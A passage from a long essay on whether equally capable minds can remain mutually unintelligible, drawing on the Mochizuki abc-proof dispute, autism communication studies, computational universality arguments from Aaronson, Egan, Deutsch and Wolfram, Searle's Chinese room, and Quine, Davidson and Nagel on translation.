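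Whether the failure is mutual depends on who is right. If the proof is sound, Scholze and Stix did not understand it, but Mochizuki seems to have understood them, since the team quotes him agreeing that their comparison fails and explaining why. If Woit is right, Scholze and Stix understood everything there was to understand, and Mochizuki cannot see that a step is missing. The failure is mutual only if Scholze and Stix missed the strategy and Mochizuki does not see that part of it still needs a proof. The team's findings so far fit this third possibility better than either of the other two.

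### Seven ways to think of a derivative

William Thurston, a geometer who also won a Fields Medal, tried to explain in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994) why able mathematicians in neighbouring fields so often cannot follow each other. One of his examples was the derivative, which every student of calculus meets, and he listed different ways of thinking about it. For the function x^2 at the point x = 3, where the derivative is 6, they look like this:

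- Infinitesimal: a tiny change in x produces a change six times as large in x^2.
- Symbolic: the rule turns x^n into n times x^(n−1), so x^2 becomes 2x, and 2 × 3 is 6.
- Logical: however small a margin we choose, the ratio of the two changes stays within that margin of 6 once the change in x is small enough.
- Geometric: the line that touches the graph at that point has a slope of 6.
- Rate: something that has travelled t^2 metres after t seconds is moving at 6 metres a second when t is 3.
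- Approximation: near 3, the best straight-line substitute for x^2 is 9 + 6(x − 3).
- Microscopic: under stronger and stronger magnification, the graph looks more and more like a straight line with a slope of 6.

Thurston saw no reason for his list of ways to think about the derivative ever to stop, and number 37 involves a "Lagrangian section of the cotangent bundle". He stressed that these were not rival definitions. The differences between them start to disappear when mathematicians write them out formally. A student who knows only the symbolic rule can work out derivatives and still be lost when a lecturer tells the class to zoom in until the curve looks straight.

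A published proof leaves out much of what its author had in mind. Readers in the same subfield can fill in the gaps because they have picked up the same habits of thought from conversation, sketches and gestures, but readers in a neighbouring subfield cannot. Thurston described audiences at general lectures who stop following within five minutes and sit in silence for the rest of the hour.

William Thurston was partly responsible for other mathematicians' failure to understand his work. In the 1970s he proved a series of striking theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers like the pages of a book. Within a few years people were leaving the subject. He thought one reason was that his papers gave his conclusions but assumed the background. They also contained cryptic remarks that mystified most readers, such as that a certain invariant measures the "helical wobble"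 of a foliation. When he moved on to three-dimensional spaces with hyperbolic geometry, he put much more effort into explaining the background, and others joined in. His ability had not changed, so the difference must have come from how he explained the work, or perhaps from the subject.

Mochizuki explains his own case similarly. He says that many mathematicians find IUT hard to study because it relies on thinking of mathematical objects as the products of algorithms, which they are not used to doing. But on Thurston's account, long conversations with an expert should solve this problem. Project LANA's members had such conversations and learned most of the theory, yet they are still stuck at one step, even with Hoshi there to answer questions. Unfamiliar habits of thought don't easily explain this, which makes a gap in the proof more likely.

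### Misunderstanding in ordinary conversation

The Mochizuki dispute is a single case that can't be repeated, and mathematicians are an unusual group. Psychologists have looked for mutual failures of understanding in larger samples, particularly between autistic and non-autistic people.

For decades, most researchers attributed misunderstandings between autistic and non-autistic people to a social deficit in the autistic person. The sociologist Damian Milton, who is autistic, disputed this in *On the ontological status of autism* (2012). He argued that when two people experience the world very differently, each will find the other hard to read, and he called this the double empathy problem. Non-autistic people also misjudge autistic people, but that isn't considered a disorder. Milton's paper contained no experiment, but it suggests that autistic people should communicate well with each other,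 that non-autistic people should too, and that most of the trouble should arise between the two groups.

In *Autistic peer-to-peer information transfer is highly effective* (2020), Catherine Crompton and colleagues tested how well autistic and non-autistic adults pass information to each other. They arranged 72 adults in nine chains of eight. Three chains were autistic, three were non-autistic, and three alternated between the two. A researcher told the first person in each chain a story, that person retold it to the second, and so on down the chain, and the researchers counted how many details remained. The autistic chains kept about as many details as the non-autistic ones. The mixed chains lost details significantly faster, and people in them reported less rapport with their partners.

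These results fitted Milton's idea very well, but there were only three chains of each kind. The people in a chain are not independent, because nobody can pass on a detail that an earlier person dropped, so one forgetful person near the start of a mixed chain could have produced much of the difference.

Crompton and colleagues repeated the experiment with 311 people and reported the results in *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people* (2025). The mixed chains passed on as much as the others, so the main finding of 2020 did not replicate. Autistic people again did as well as non-autistic people, which still counts against the idea of a simple deficit. Participants again tended to feel more rapport with people like themselves, so people can feel less rapport with each other and still pass on as much of a story. Retelling a story requires less than understanding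 someone's reasoning, so a better test for our purposes would ask listeners to predict where a speaker's plan would go wrong.

People can also misunderstand each other because they attach different meanings to the same words. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (2023), Louis Marti and colleagues tested for this by asking people which of two animals was more similar to a third, for example whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin, and whether features such as "heavy" applied to each animal. They did the same for politicians. They then grouped people who gave similar answers and estimated how many groups their sample had missed, with a method ecologists use to estimate the number of unseen species. Even common nouns had at least ten to thirty distinct meanings in the population. The chance that two random people shared the same concept of a penguin was only about 12 per cent.

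That number depends on how finely the method divides people, so it doesn't show that seven out of eight conversations about penguins fail. Two people who disagree about whether penguins are heavy may both know what a penguin weighs, but one is comparing it to other birds and the other to whales. A single question would clear this up. More worryingly, people rarely thought to ask. Participants usually expected most others to agree with them, even when hardly anyone else had given the same answer.

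Mathematicians write definitions partly to prevent such misunderstandings, but they do not always work. Much of the dispute over Corollary 3.12 concerns when two things count as the same. Scholze and Stix thought they could treat the copies as one without losing anything, while Mochizuki thought this destroyed the proof. The positions are nearly reversed in the step that stopped Project LANA, where Mochizuki regards two calculations as obviously equivalent and the others cannot see why.

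### Telling depth from confusion

When nobody can follow a colleague's ideas, it can be hard to tell whether the colleague has seen something everyone else has missed or is just confused. In *You will probably not understand this* (2019), the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder describes some well-known physicists who have spent decades developing their own frameworks and ways of expressing themselves, and have become incomprehensible to everyone else without noticing. In her account, they write paper after paper about a potentially brilliant insight that they never quite make clear. One of her readers replied that there might be hidden gems behind the private language, or there might just be "a lot of blithering nonsense". Aaronson had much the same doubt about Mulmuley's ideas.

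If Mochizuki has no argument at the disputed step, there is nothing to understand, and the case is one of ordinary error defended for an unusually long time. The deadlock he describes could arise whether he is wrong or far ahead of his time. By his account, when he tells people that the logic is very simple, they accuse him of insulting their intelligence or insist that nothing so simple could prove the abc conjecture. When he tells them to study the papers in detail, they say they cannot find the motivation without first seeing a clear summary.

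We can look instead at whether other people can rebuild the work. In 2002 and 2003 Grigori Perelman, who had been working alone in St Petersburg, posted about seventy terse pages that proved the Poincaré conjecture, a claim about which three-dimensional spaces are really spheres. He soon withdrew from mathematics, but several teams filled in the details within a few years, and John Morgan and Gang Tian published theirs as a monograph in 2007. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) describes how a team used that monograph to translate the proof into Lean, and another team independently announced its own translation. Perelman's proof had been hard to follow because he left out a lot, which other people could supply without him.

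Attempts to rebuild Mochizuki's proof have gone less well. In *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy*, Joshi (2025) rejects the objections of Scholze and Stix. But he also argues that Mochizuki's papers have a serious gap because they lack a way to produce the many distinct versions of arithmetic that the proof needs. Joshi says his own theory provides them. Mochizuki and Scholze have both dismissed Joshi's work. Even if Joshi is right, he had to add much new mathematics, whereas the teams who studied Perelman's papers were mostly filling in steps.

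A private method can also earn trust by producing results that outsiders can check. In 1913 Srinivasa Ramanujan, a clerk in Madras, sent G. H. Hardy in Cambridge pages of formulas with almost no proofs. Hardy recognised a few, proved others with some effort, and concluded that the ones he could not prove must be true, because nobody would have had the imagination to invent them. Some of Ramanujan's claims about prime numbers were wrong, but Hardy had correctly judged him a mathematician of the highest order long before understanding how he worked.

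Mochizuki's theory has produced checkable results, but they are a weak test of it. *The inter-universal Teichmüller theory and new Diophantine results over the rational numbers* (Zhou, 2025) uses a slightly modified version to derive an explicit limit for sums where L, the logarithm of a × b × c, is at least 700, which means the product has at least 305 digits. For these sums, L is at most 3 times the logarithm of d, plus an error of 8 times the square root of L × log L. A single counterexample would refute this limit. But when L is 700, the error alone is about 542, so a counterexample of that size would need c to be greater than d^4.4. The largest c known relative to d, for any sum, is d^1.63, so nobody would expect to find a counterexample there whether Mochizuki is right or wrong. Zhou also derives Fermat's Last Theorem for prime exponents of 11 and above, but Andrew Wiles proved that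 theorem by other means in the 1990s, and a faulty argument can reach a true conclusion.

Computer checking is the most decisive test of a proof. In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. Referees spent years on the proof but could not certify all of it, so Hales turned to computer checking, according to The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*. He and a large team finished in 2014 and confirmed that the proof was correct.

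Mochizuki also welcomes Lean, mainly as a way of communicating, since he thinks the logic is simple. In April 2026 he reported that his group had written Lean code for the last part of the step from Theorem 3.11 to Corollary 3.12, and that it recorded the logic in a form nobody could deny. But he called the code skeletal and said it was not ready for release. He divides the task into five stages and places his group early in the first. The missing detail matters because Lean checks only whether a conclusion follows from what the code assumes. If the code assumes large parts of the theory without proof, it can pass Lean's check even when the disputed claim is hidden in one of those parts.

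In 2023 the internet entrepreneur Nobuo Kawakami offered a million dollars for the first paper to show an essential flaw in the theory, NHK reports. The prize may be hard to win even if the proof fails. Critics can sometimes refute a false statement with a counterexample, but if an argument is missing they can only point out the gap, and the proof's author can always say that they have not yet understood it.

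On balance, the evidence points to a gap in the proof. The members of Project LANA were skilled and sympathetic, and they had an expert to teach them. They learned enough of the theory to defend it against its best-known objection, but they still found no argument at the step where Scholze and Stix had stopped. But if a complete Lean proof appears, some of the best mathematicians in the world will have spent more than a decade failing to see a step that its author considers elementary. That would be the closest any human case has come to showing that equals can remain unintelligible to each other despite great effort.

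## Does general reasoning ability guarantee understanding?

Several writers think that anyone who can reason abstractly can understand whatever any other reasoner understands, given enough time and somewhere to take notes. If they are right, no failure of understanding between minds of comparable capability is permanent. They would expect even Mochizuki's most baffled critics to be capable of eventually understanding him if a complete Lean proof vindicated his work.

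### One computer can imitate another

The argument that general reasoning ability guarantees understanding starts from universality. A person with enough paper can imitate any Turing machine, and a program could presumably reproduce how any other mind works, however strange. It seems to follow that each mind can imitate every other, and that whatever one understands, the rest can come to understand.

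Damien Sullivan posted an early version of this argument to a mailing list in 1996, in *PHIL: Counter-Yudkowsky*. He compared the differences between minds to the difference between a computer with 4 kilobytes of memory and one with 16 megabytes. He said a difference in kind would be like the one between any computer and a wristwatch, and he thought only faith could lead anyone to believe in minds that far above ours.

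Aaronson gave a mathematical reason for the same view. A finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and no tape to write on, can tell whether a row of symbols contains an even number of 1s. It can't tell, for rows of every length, whether there are as many 1s as 0s, because it has nowhere to keep a count that may grow without limit. A Turing machine can do both. Someone who had seen this jump in power might expect another one, to machines as far beyond Turing's as Turing's are beyond automata. But in *The Singularity Is Far* Aaronson pointed out that there is a ceiling. Past a certain threshold every machine can simulate every other, and some are just slower. (Logicians have defined imaginary machines above the ceiling, but nobody knows how to build one.)

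In *Interview with Greg Egan* (2009), an extract that the philosopher Russell Blackford posted from their conversation, the science-fiction writer Greg Egan said that his 1988 Amiga could do anything his 2008 iMac could, except respond to outside events in real time, if he had the patience to swap floppy disks all day. He suspected that something similar holds for minds. Billion-year-old aliens would know a great deal that we don't, but with "enough patience, and a very large notebook" we could come to grips with whatever they told us.

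David Deutsch, a physicist and a founder of quantum computing, argued for a stronger conclusion in *The Beginning of Infinity*. The astrophysicist Martin Rees had suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond our brains' capacity. Deutsch replied, in a passage that readers debate in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, that if capacity means speed and memory, computers can make up the shortfall, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. If it means something that no extra speed or memory could fix, he thinks Rees is in effect claiming that the world is not explicable, which Deutsch considers no better than appealing to the supernatural.

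Part of the world could be explicable to some reasoners and not to others without being supernatural. *Book Review: The Beginning of Infinity* says that Deutsch wants good explanations to be hard to vary. A realm that only superhumans grasp fails this test because it could "explain" any facts. That is a good reason not to use such a realm to explain anything, but a weak reason to think that every reasoner can understand every other.

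Aaronson's claim is the most modest, since it concerns what machines can compute and how fast. Egan extends it to minds by analogy, and imagines a human who has only time and paper. Deutsch allows far more help. In *David Deutsch*, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that we could use any faster hardware to speed up our own thinking. If some thought needed a special piece of brain, an artificial device that sent the same signals to the rest of the brain would do just as well. One reader of Deutsch's book accepted that he might come to understand anything if engineers slowly merged new hardware with his brain, but said his future self could not necessarily explain what it understood to him as he is now. Deutsch's remedy may work by making one mind more like the other, which is different from two minds understanding each other as they are.

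### The price of a day's thought

In one day, Aaronson's human who thinks 10,000 times as fast as the rest of us does what would take anyone else about 27 years without sleep, or 82 years at eight hours a day, which is longer than a working life. An hour of the fast thinker's work would take us about five years of forty-hour weeks, roughly the length of a doctorate.

We would seldom have to replay all of the fast thinker's reasoning to understand its result. Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for about seven years, but his proof takes less time to read because he left out the dead ends. If the fast thinker did the same, we might need only months to follow a day of its work.

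In another way, though, the figure of 27 years makes the argument look much stronger than it is. Aaronson's fast thinker is human, so the thoughts we replay are already in a form that a human brain can have. If the mind had a different design, we would have to rely on universality and simulate it. Wolfram, in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* (2025), estimates that a human brain has perhaps 100 trillion connections between neurons. If an alien brain of the same size needed only one simple operation per connection for each second of thought, a person doing one operation a second by hand would take more than three million years to simulate that second. To hold one number for each connection, at 5,000 numbers per page, Egan's notebook would need a stack of paper about 1,000 kilometres high.

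On Egan's terms, an equal with a different kind of brain would be vastly harder to follow than a human who thinks ten thousand times faster than we do. A computer could do the simulating for us, but it is not obvious what we would learn from it.

### Carrying out the steps

A number is divisible by 9 exactly when the sum of its digits is. The digits of 432 add up to 9, so 432 is divisible by 9. A child can apply this rule perfectly with no idea why it works. Someone who understands it sees that 432 is 4 × 99 + 3 × 9 + (4 + 3 + 2), and that 9 always divides the first two parts. That person can also tell that the same trick works for 3 and fails for 7, which the child could not learn just by applying the rule for 9.

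Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about superhuman AI since the 1990s, made a similar point in reply to Kruel. He said that some people could learn to carry out the steps of a universal Turing machine but could never learn linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices. A universal machine can run a program that does linear algebra, so by Egan's standard nothing in the subject is beyond these people. Yet they cannot even represent some problems to themselves.

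Yudkowsky offered no data, and a teacher's giving up does not prove that the pupil could never have learned. Patel challenged Deutsch with a survey in which more than a fifth of American adults scored at the lowest level of literacy, where people cannot add up the amounts on a bank deposit slip. Deutsch answered that this was far too many people for a hardware defect to explain. He thought they lacked knowledge and a strong enough reason to acquire it, and compared them to a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but will never put in the work. Patel objected that identical twins raised apart get similar IQ scores, with a correlation of about 0.8. Deutsch replied that researchers cannot have controlled for every way adults treat children.

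Deutsch conceded that wanting to learn is not enough, because it also matters whether a person's existing software is "conceptually ready". One of Egan's readers had made a similar point about chess programs. Chessmaster and Rybka ran on the same hardware, but Rybka was about 400 rating points stronger, enough to take roughly ten points out of eleven in a match. A computer may be universal even if a program running on it can do only one thing. If a mind is more like a program than like a computer, we can infer little from the brain's universality about what the mind can grasp.

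In *Re: PHIL: Counter-Yudkowsky* (1996), Yudkowsky had answered Sullivan with a different example, a man who has lost both his sight and the part of the brain that pictures things. Yudkowsky thought this man could comprehend an Escher painting, but only intellectually. This limit is less serious than it sounds. One of Escher's pictures shows a staircase that climbs in a closed loop. From a list of the steps, the blind man could work out that four flights that all go up cannot bring a walker back to the bottom. He could say exactly where the trick in the drawing lies and design another drawing that uses it. He would understand the reasoning without knowing what it is like to see the picture.

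In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He follows the rules, matching characters by their shapes, and passes out answers so good that everyone takes him for a native speaker, although he doesn't understand a word. Searle concluded that a computer doesn't understand anything merely by running a program. Many critics replied that the man is only part of a system, and that the whole system of man, rules and notes does understand Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and still not know what any of the characters meant.

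We can leave that dispute open, because both sides agree that the man with the rule book does not understand Chinese. If a person simulated an alien mind in a notebook, some might say that the notebook now contained a second mind, which understood the alien's theories, but the person would still only be following the steps without understanding those theories. In *Singularity Fun Theory*, Yudkowsky imagined someone in this position, Carol, who is bored while she carries out the operations of a superintelligence that is having fun.

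### Learning from a simulation

The best reply is that the clerk can do more than obey. Someone who can run another mind on paper can also stop it, rewind it, change one symbol and run it again, which is more access than neuroscientists have to a brain. The man in Searle's room could notice which characters turn up together, guess what kind of word each one is, and test his guesses on the next question.

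How much the clerk in Searle's Chinese room can learn by studying his rule book depends on the rules. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) considers a rule book that is a giant table listing every conversation two people could realistically have, with the next thing to say beside each one. The table is finite, so it could exist in principle, but it would not fit inside the observable universe. The clerk would find only entries to study in it. Some of Searle's critics argued that a program compact enough to be real would have to contain representations of abstract ideas and ways of learning and reasoning. Aaronson finds this interesting but declines to say whether such a program would be conscious. A compact program would at least be worth the clerk's study, because its parts would do recognisable jobs.

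Even so, the steps of a process can hide the reason for its result. Suppose a program tries to put ten pigeons into nine holes with no more than one in each. It could test all of the roughly 3.5 billion possible assignments and correctly report that none works. An observer who followed every attempt could still miss the reason, which is that ten is more than nine. Aaronson uses a larger version of this problem because large classes of algorithms provably need exponential time to solve it, while a person can see the answer at a glance.

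Defenders could try to close the gap between simulating and understanding by using a stronger definition of "universal". *Are Human Brains Universal?* suggests, roughly, that a universal mind can eventually learn any real-world subject that another agent can learn, though it acknowledges that this is not a rigorous definition. If humans are universal in this sense, they can by definition learn whatever aliens can. If they are universal only in Turing's sense, they can simulate the aliens, but whether they would understand them remains open. The argument seems strong because it is easy to confuse the two meanings. Turing's proof is about simulation, and nobody has proved the corresponding claim about learning.

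### When "in principle" means very little

Egan's argument assumes unlimited patience and paper, but every actual reasoner has a limited supply of both. Aaronson's essay warns at length against ignoring this. Writing down a thousand-digit number takes a few minutes, while counting up to it would take longer than the universe will last. Both tasks are possible in principle, but he thinks a gap this large amounts to a difference in kind, even though the tasks differ only in the number of steps.

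Aaronson's best example concerns prime numbers. In 2011 the largest known prime was 2^43112609 − 1, which has about 13 million digits. We could easily write a program that would eventually find the next prime, yet we don't say that we know that prime too. Aaronson's explanation is that we have a fast method for producing the digits of the first number, but no fast method that we can prove will find the second. Saying that we could understand an alien theory in principle may be like saying that we know the next prime.

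He also suggests that knowing something often means having a method that answers a range of questions in a reasonable time. Most people can confirm fairly quickly that 43 × 37 is 1,591. Far fewer could say what its prime factors are, although the fact is the same. Understanding another mind's reasoning is similar. People who understand a proof can say, after some thought, what would happen if we dropped one of its assumptions. Someone who needed three million years of arithmetic for each answer would not understand it in any ordinary sense, so the phrase "given enough time" leaves out part of what we meant by understanding.

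Three million years is too slow and an afternoon is not, even if, as a defender could object, no sharp line separates slow from too slow. Aaronson agrees that there is no sharp line, and says that complexity theory has not yet come close to a satisfying account of knowledge.

### Pencils, computers and very long proofs

Deutsch likes Einstein's remark that he and his pencil were cleverer than he was alone. Much of the case for universality depends on such external memory aids. Critics of Deutsch pointed out that a truly universal machine needs unlimited memory, which no human has. A defender replied that we can make more memory whenever we need it. This is a fair answer, since a Turing machine also uses only a finite stretch of tape at any moment.

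Working memory is a harder problem. Wolfram puts it at five to seven items for an adult, and another of Egan's readers argued that we cannot understand a complex set of relations unless we can hold enough of it in mind at once. Writing the relations down doesn't help much, because we still have to look at one part at a time. Giving a complicated thing a name does help. The determinant of even a modest table of numbers has billions of products when written out in full, but a mathematician thinks of it as a single object with a few useful properties. But naming only works when there is some pattern to name, so it wouldn't help with billions of unrelated products.

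Defenders also argue that a reader who can check that one line of a proof follows from the lines before it can check a proof of any length, even if only a few lines fit in memory at a time. This is true, but being able to check a proof is weak evidence of being able to understand it. Someone who spent ten seconds on each line of the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, eight hours a day, would finish in about sixteen years and might still have no idea why the theorem is true.

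Another defence, from the 1990s mailing-list debate, seems more promising. It borrows three programming languages from Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. BlooP allows only loops with a limit set in advance, FlooP removes the limit and becomes universal, and GlooP is supposed to be more powerful still but turns out to be a myth. *Re: Singularity-worship* suggests that humans may be like FlooP. Future minds could then be vastly better at inventing ideas, or find far more things obvious, without being able to comprehend anything that we can't.

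This fits the case of P versus NP, whose concepts were much harder to discover than to learn. But the distinction only helps if difficult inventions generally come with explanations that are easy to follow. Yudkowsky did not expect that from minds far beyond ours. In another message, titled *Re: Singularity-worship*, he predicted that they would use basic concepts that human brains could only simulate "through billions of years of labor", and he called Turing-equivalence practically irrelevant. The same worry also applies to minds of equal capability whose basic concepts differ from ours.

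### Is the weather our equal?

Stephen Wolfram, a physicist who runs a software company, starts from a similar premise but reaches almost the opposite conclusion. He has spent decades studying very simple programs. One of them works on a row of black and white cells. A cell in the next row is white if it and both its neighbours had the same colour in the current row, or if only its left neighbour was black. Otherwise it is black. Matthew Cook, who worked for Wolfram at the time, proved that this rule is universal, meaning that it can run any program if given the right starting row.

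Wolfram drew his Principle of Computational Equivalence from examples like this. It holds that almost all processes whose behaviour is not obviously simple perform equally sophisticated computations. This conjecture goes far beyond what anyone has proved. If it is true, universality is not unique to minds, because storms and waterfalls have it too.

In *Alien Intelligence and the Concept of Technology*, Wolfram imagines a spacecraft that reaches a planet covered in swirling patterns. It sends down a probe, the pattern changes slightly, the craft sends another probe, and the exchange soon resembles a conversation. Wolfram notes that this is just physics, as is everything that happens on Earth. He concludes that the swirls, like our own weather, are alien intelligences. They are computationally as sophisticated as we are, but we see no purpose in what they do. He thinks computational universality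 should make it possible in principle to translate between their computations and our thoughts, but doubts that we could do so in practice while remaining the kind of minds we are.

Comparable capability, as we defined it, requires similar success on a wide range of problems. Nobody understands a storm as one reasoner understands another, but the weather has no record of solving problems, so this doesn't show that minds of comparable capability can be mutually unintelligible.

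Wolfram could reply that a storm does solve problems, but we don't know how to read the answers. Aaronson's essay contains a good response, which he aimed at philosophers who had made a similar claim about waterfalls. To have a waterfall choose our chess moves, we would have to encode the position in the water at the top and decode a move from the water at the bottom. We can always pick a code that produces a good move, but only by working out that move first. Aaronson conjectures that any chess program that consults a waterfall could play just as well without it. Similarly, a storm isn't solving problems if the interpreter has to work out all the answers.

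### Equal brains with different concepts

Wolfram's essay on bigger brains is more useful here because he separates what brains do from computation in general. He argues that for many processes, the only way to find out what will happen is to go through every step. He calls this computational irreducibility. Brains can still make some predictions because even these processes have some regularities that let us skip ahead. For example, astronomers can predict an eclipse centuries in advance without following the Moon through every moment. We turn such regularities into concepts, name them, and build further concepts from them.

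There are endlessly many regularities to find, and Wolfram thinks human history has led us to one collection among many. Two brains of the same size might handle the same number of concepts and still have different ones. He expects they could translate each other's concepts if they grew up in similar surroundings, much as people translate between human languages. He is less sure about brains that sense different aspects of reality. A creature that lived mainly by smell might think in terms of fluids that drift and mix, and have little use for the idea of a separate object.

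Such a creature could be our equal and still baffle us, and we can roughly estimate for how long. Wolfram notes that human languages typically have about 30,000 common words. If the creature had as many concepts, all of them new to us, and we learned ten a day, we would need about eight years. People do train for that long. He also says that today's neural networks can easily contain millions of patterns that look like concepts without names. At ten a day, learning one million would take about 274 years.

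Both figures could be badly wrong. A given piece of reasoning uses only a small part of a mind's concepts, which would shorten the work. But Wolfram has found that people learning his programming language can usually take in only one new level of abstraction at a time, and need to get used to it before moving on to the next. If the creature's concepts were built up in many levels, the number of levels would matter more than the number of concepts.

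### What universality gives two equals

Two equally capable minds think at about the same speed, so Aaronson's factor of 10,000 doesn't apply. If each could have the other's thoughts directly, a day's reasoning would take a day to replay. Any extra time comes from the difference in design, and could range from almost none, for two people who went to the same school, to three million years per second of thought, for someone who has to simulate a foreign brain by hand.

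Universality rules out one kind of permanent failure. If a mind works by computation and we have a full description of it, we can reproduce every step of its reasoning. Simulating the mind might also lead to understanding, because a reader could in principle go through every possible text in order of length, treating each as a candidate explanation of the mind's reasoning. To test one, the reader would use it to predict what the mind will conclude about new problems and where it will go wrong, then compare those predictions with the simulation. This search will eventually reach a written explanation that the reader could follow, if one exists. Nothing in Turing's work guarantees that one does, and without one the failure to understand is permanent.

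Searching through every possible text for an explanation would be hopeless, because a single page of 2,000 characters in an alphabet of thirty could be written in about 10^2954 ways. Two equally capable minds might therefore never find a good explanation even if one exists, and their failure would then be persistent rather than permanent. The mind that already understands the reasoning could write the page instead, but it would have to know which concepts its reader has, and the two would need some words in common.

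## Could two languages be impossible to translate?

Two minds with no words in common have to begin by translating. In *Word and Object* (1960), the philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist translating an unknown language without an interpreter, a dictionary or a related language. A rabbit runs past and a local says "Gavagai". The linguist guesses that this means "rabbit", tests the guess by saying "Gavagai?" on other occasions, and finds that people agree when a rabbit is in view and disagree otherwise.

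Quine pointed out that the same evidence fits other translations. Wherever there is a rabbit, there are also joined-up rabbit parts. The linguist could point to an ear, then to the tail, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. An ear and a tail are different parts of one rabbit, so a yes seems to favour "rabbit". But the linguist also had to guess which local word means "same". If the word used in the question means "belongs with", people who were talking about parts would say yes too. Quine concluded that two complete translation manuals could fit everything the speakers would ever say and still give incompatible translations.

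Having several good translations is a different problem from having none, and it does little harm to understanding. One linguist may report that there is a rabbit in the trap, and another that there are joined-up rabbit parts. Both will expect a meal, and both can see that the hunter's plan will fail if the trap has a hole. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn (*Dubbing and Redubbing*) thought that most of Quine's arguments supported equally well the opposite conclusion, that there is often no translation at all. Donald Davidson (*On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, 1974) argued that we cannot make sense of the idea of a language that nobody could translate into ours.

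### Davidson on total failure

Davidson was attacking the idea that different cultures or periods may have different conceptual schemes, stocks of concepts with which they sort their experience, and that some of these schemes may be closed to outsiders. He began with total failure, where we can translate no significant part of a language. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Conceptual schemes go with languages. If we can translate one language into another, their speakers share a scheme, so a truly different scheme needs a language that we cannot translate.
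2. To claim that there is such a language, we need some way of recognising it as a language without translating it.
3. The usual suggestions are that a language is whatever organises the world, or organises experience, or whatever fits one of them.
4. Organising is no help. We organise a closet by arranging the shoes and shirts in it, and nobody would know how to organise the closet itself. A language that organises the world must therefore pick out separate things in it, and one that organises experience must pick out separate events, such as losing a button or stubbing a toe. Such a language would be very like our own.
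5. Fitting is no help either. A theory that fits all possible evidence, past, present and future, is simply a true theory. An alien scheme would then be one that is "largely true but not translatable".
6. We have no grasp of truth, as applied to a language, that is independent of translation. The description in step 5 therefore gives us nothing to look for.

The argument depends mostly on its sixth step, which comes from the logician Alfred Tarski. Tarski required a theory of truth for any language to state, for every sentence in it, when that sentence is true. For German, one such statement is that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white. The first half names the German sentence, and the second half translates it into English. If a sentence had no English translation, we could not write the second half. Davidson thought Tarski's requirement captured our best intuition about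 how we use the concept of truth, so he saw little hope for any test of alien schemes that separates truth from translation.

There is a much shorter argument for the same conclusion. Any evidence that we could never interpret some activity is also evidence that the activity isn't speech. Davidson believed this, but he didn't want to reach the conclusion simply by defining a language as something we can translate.

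Davidson also considered a counterexample. Suppose we can translate Saturnian into English, and the Saturnians can translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but nobody can translate Plutonian into English. Small differences might add up from one language to the next, as they do across a long chain of dialects. Davidson asked how we would know that the Saturnians were translating anything. They might tell us so, but then we should wonder whether we had translated them correctly.

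That reply is too quick if we have traded with the Saturnians for a century and understand their contracts and jokes. They could also support their claim. If we gave them a pump design, they passed it on in Plutonian, and the pump arrived from Pluto a month later, we would have excellent evidence that Plutonian is a language. But we would then know roughly what one long Plutonian message meant, so our failure to translate Plutonian would no longer be total. Davidson's conclusion about total failure therefore survives the example, though not for the reason he gave.

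### Charity and partial failure

Partial failure, where two languages match in most places but not in others, is more realistic. Davidson approached it by asking how an interpreter could start from nothing, observing only which sentences people accept as true, and when. What people accept depends both on what their words mean and on what they believe, and the interpreter knows neither at first.

His example is a friend who watches a ketch sail past and says, "Look at that handsome yawl." (Both boats have two masts, but they differ in where the smaller one stands.) The friend may have made a mistake about the boat. But if she has good eyesight and a clear view, it is more likely that she uses "yawl" for what other people call a ketch. We decide between these explanations by asking which beliefs it would be reasonable for her to have.

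An interpreter of a completely unknown language has no agreed meanings to start from. The interpreter has to assume that the speakers are mostly right about what is going on around them, and match their sentences to circumstances on that basis. Philosophers call this the principle of charity. Suppose Quine's linguist had translated "Gavagai" as "It is raining". The locals would then be wrong whenever they said it on seeing a rabbit in dry weather, and whenever they denied it in the rain because there was no rabbit. The linguist would have no evidence for this translation, and anyone who accepted such translations could make any word mean anything. Davidson therefore held that we have to apply charity to interpret people at all, even if we think little of their opinions.

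Charity still lets an interpreter attribute errors to people when those errors have an explanation, such as fog or a bad teacher. But we can identify a mistake only if we understand most of the speaker's related beliefs. Someone who says that whales are fish has made an error about whales only if she otherwise uses "whale" for the right animals. If she also said that whales have feathers, nest in trees and sing at dawn, we would conclude that she was talking about birds.

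Davidson also argued against partly different conceptual schemes. When people reject a sentence that we accept, we can say that they have a different belief, or that they have a different concept and we have mistranslated them. No evidence settles which to say, so we can never be in a position to judge that others have radically different concepts. He didn't conclude that everyone shares a single scheme, because he thought the idea of one scheme makes no sense if the idea of many doesn't.

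Mathematicians reading Mochizuki faced this choice when he called two calculations equivalent and they could not see why. Either he was wrong or he meant something else by "equivalent". The members of Project LANA applied a version of charity to an earlier part of the dispute by taking him to mean a comparison that might work rather than one that plainly fails.

The case also shows that charity guarantees little. The two sides agree about chairs, trains and nearly all of mathematics, far more than Davidson requires, yet they have spent years failing to understand each other about one step. People who are right about most things can share most of their true beliefs but not the ones a particular argument depends on.

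### Nagel's nine-year-olds

In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel accused Davidson of treating the limits of our minds as the limits of the world. He imagined a community of people with a permanent mental age of nine, who could never understand Maxwell's equations or Gödel's theorem. We could translate their language into part of ours. If one of their philosophers argued that nothing could be true unless they could express it, we would know that she was wrong.

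Nagel then supposed that nobody more capable had ever existed. Electricity would still obey Maxwell's equations, so the philosopher would still be wrong, although nobody could tell her. We might be in her position too, whether or not there are superior beings to notice it. On this view, Davidson confuses what exists with what we could detect, and his argument shows at most that we would never have grounds to call something an untranslatable language.

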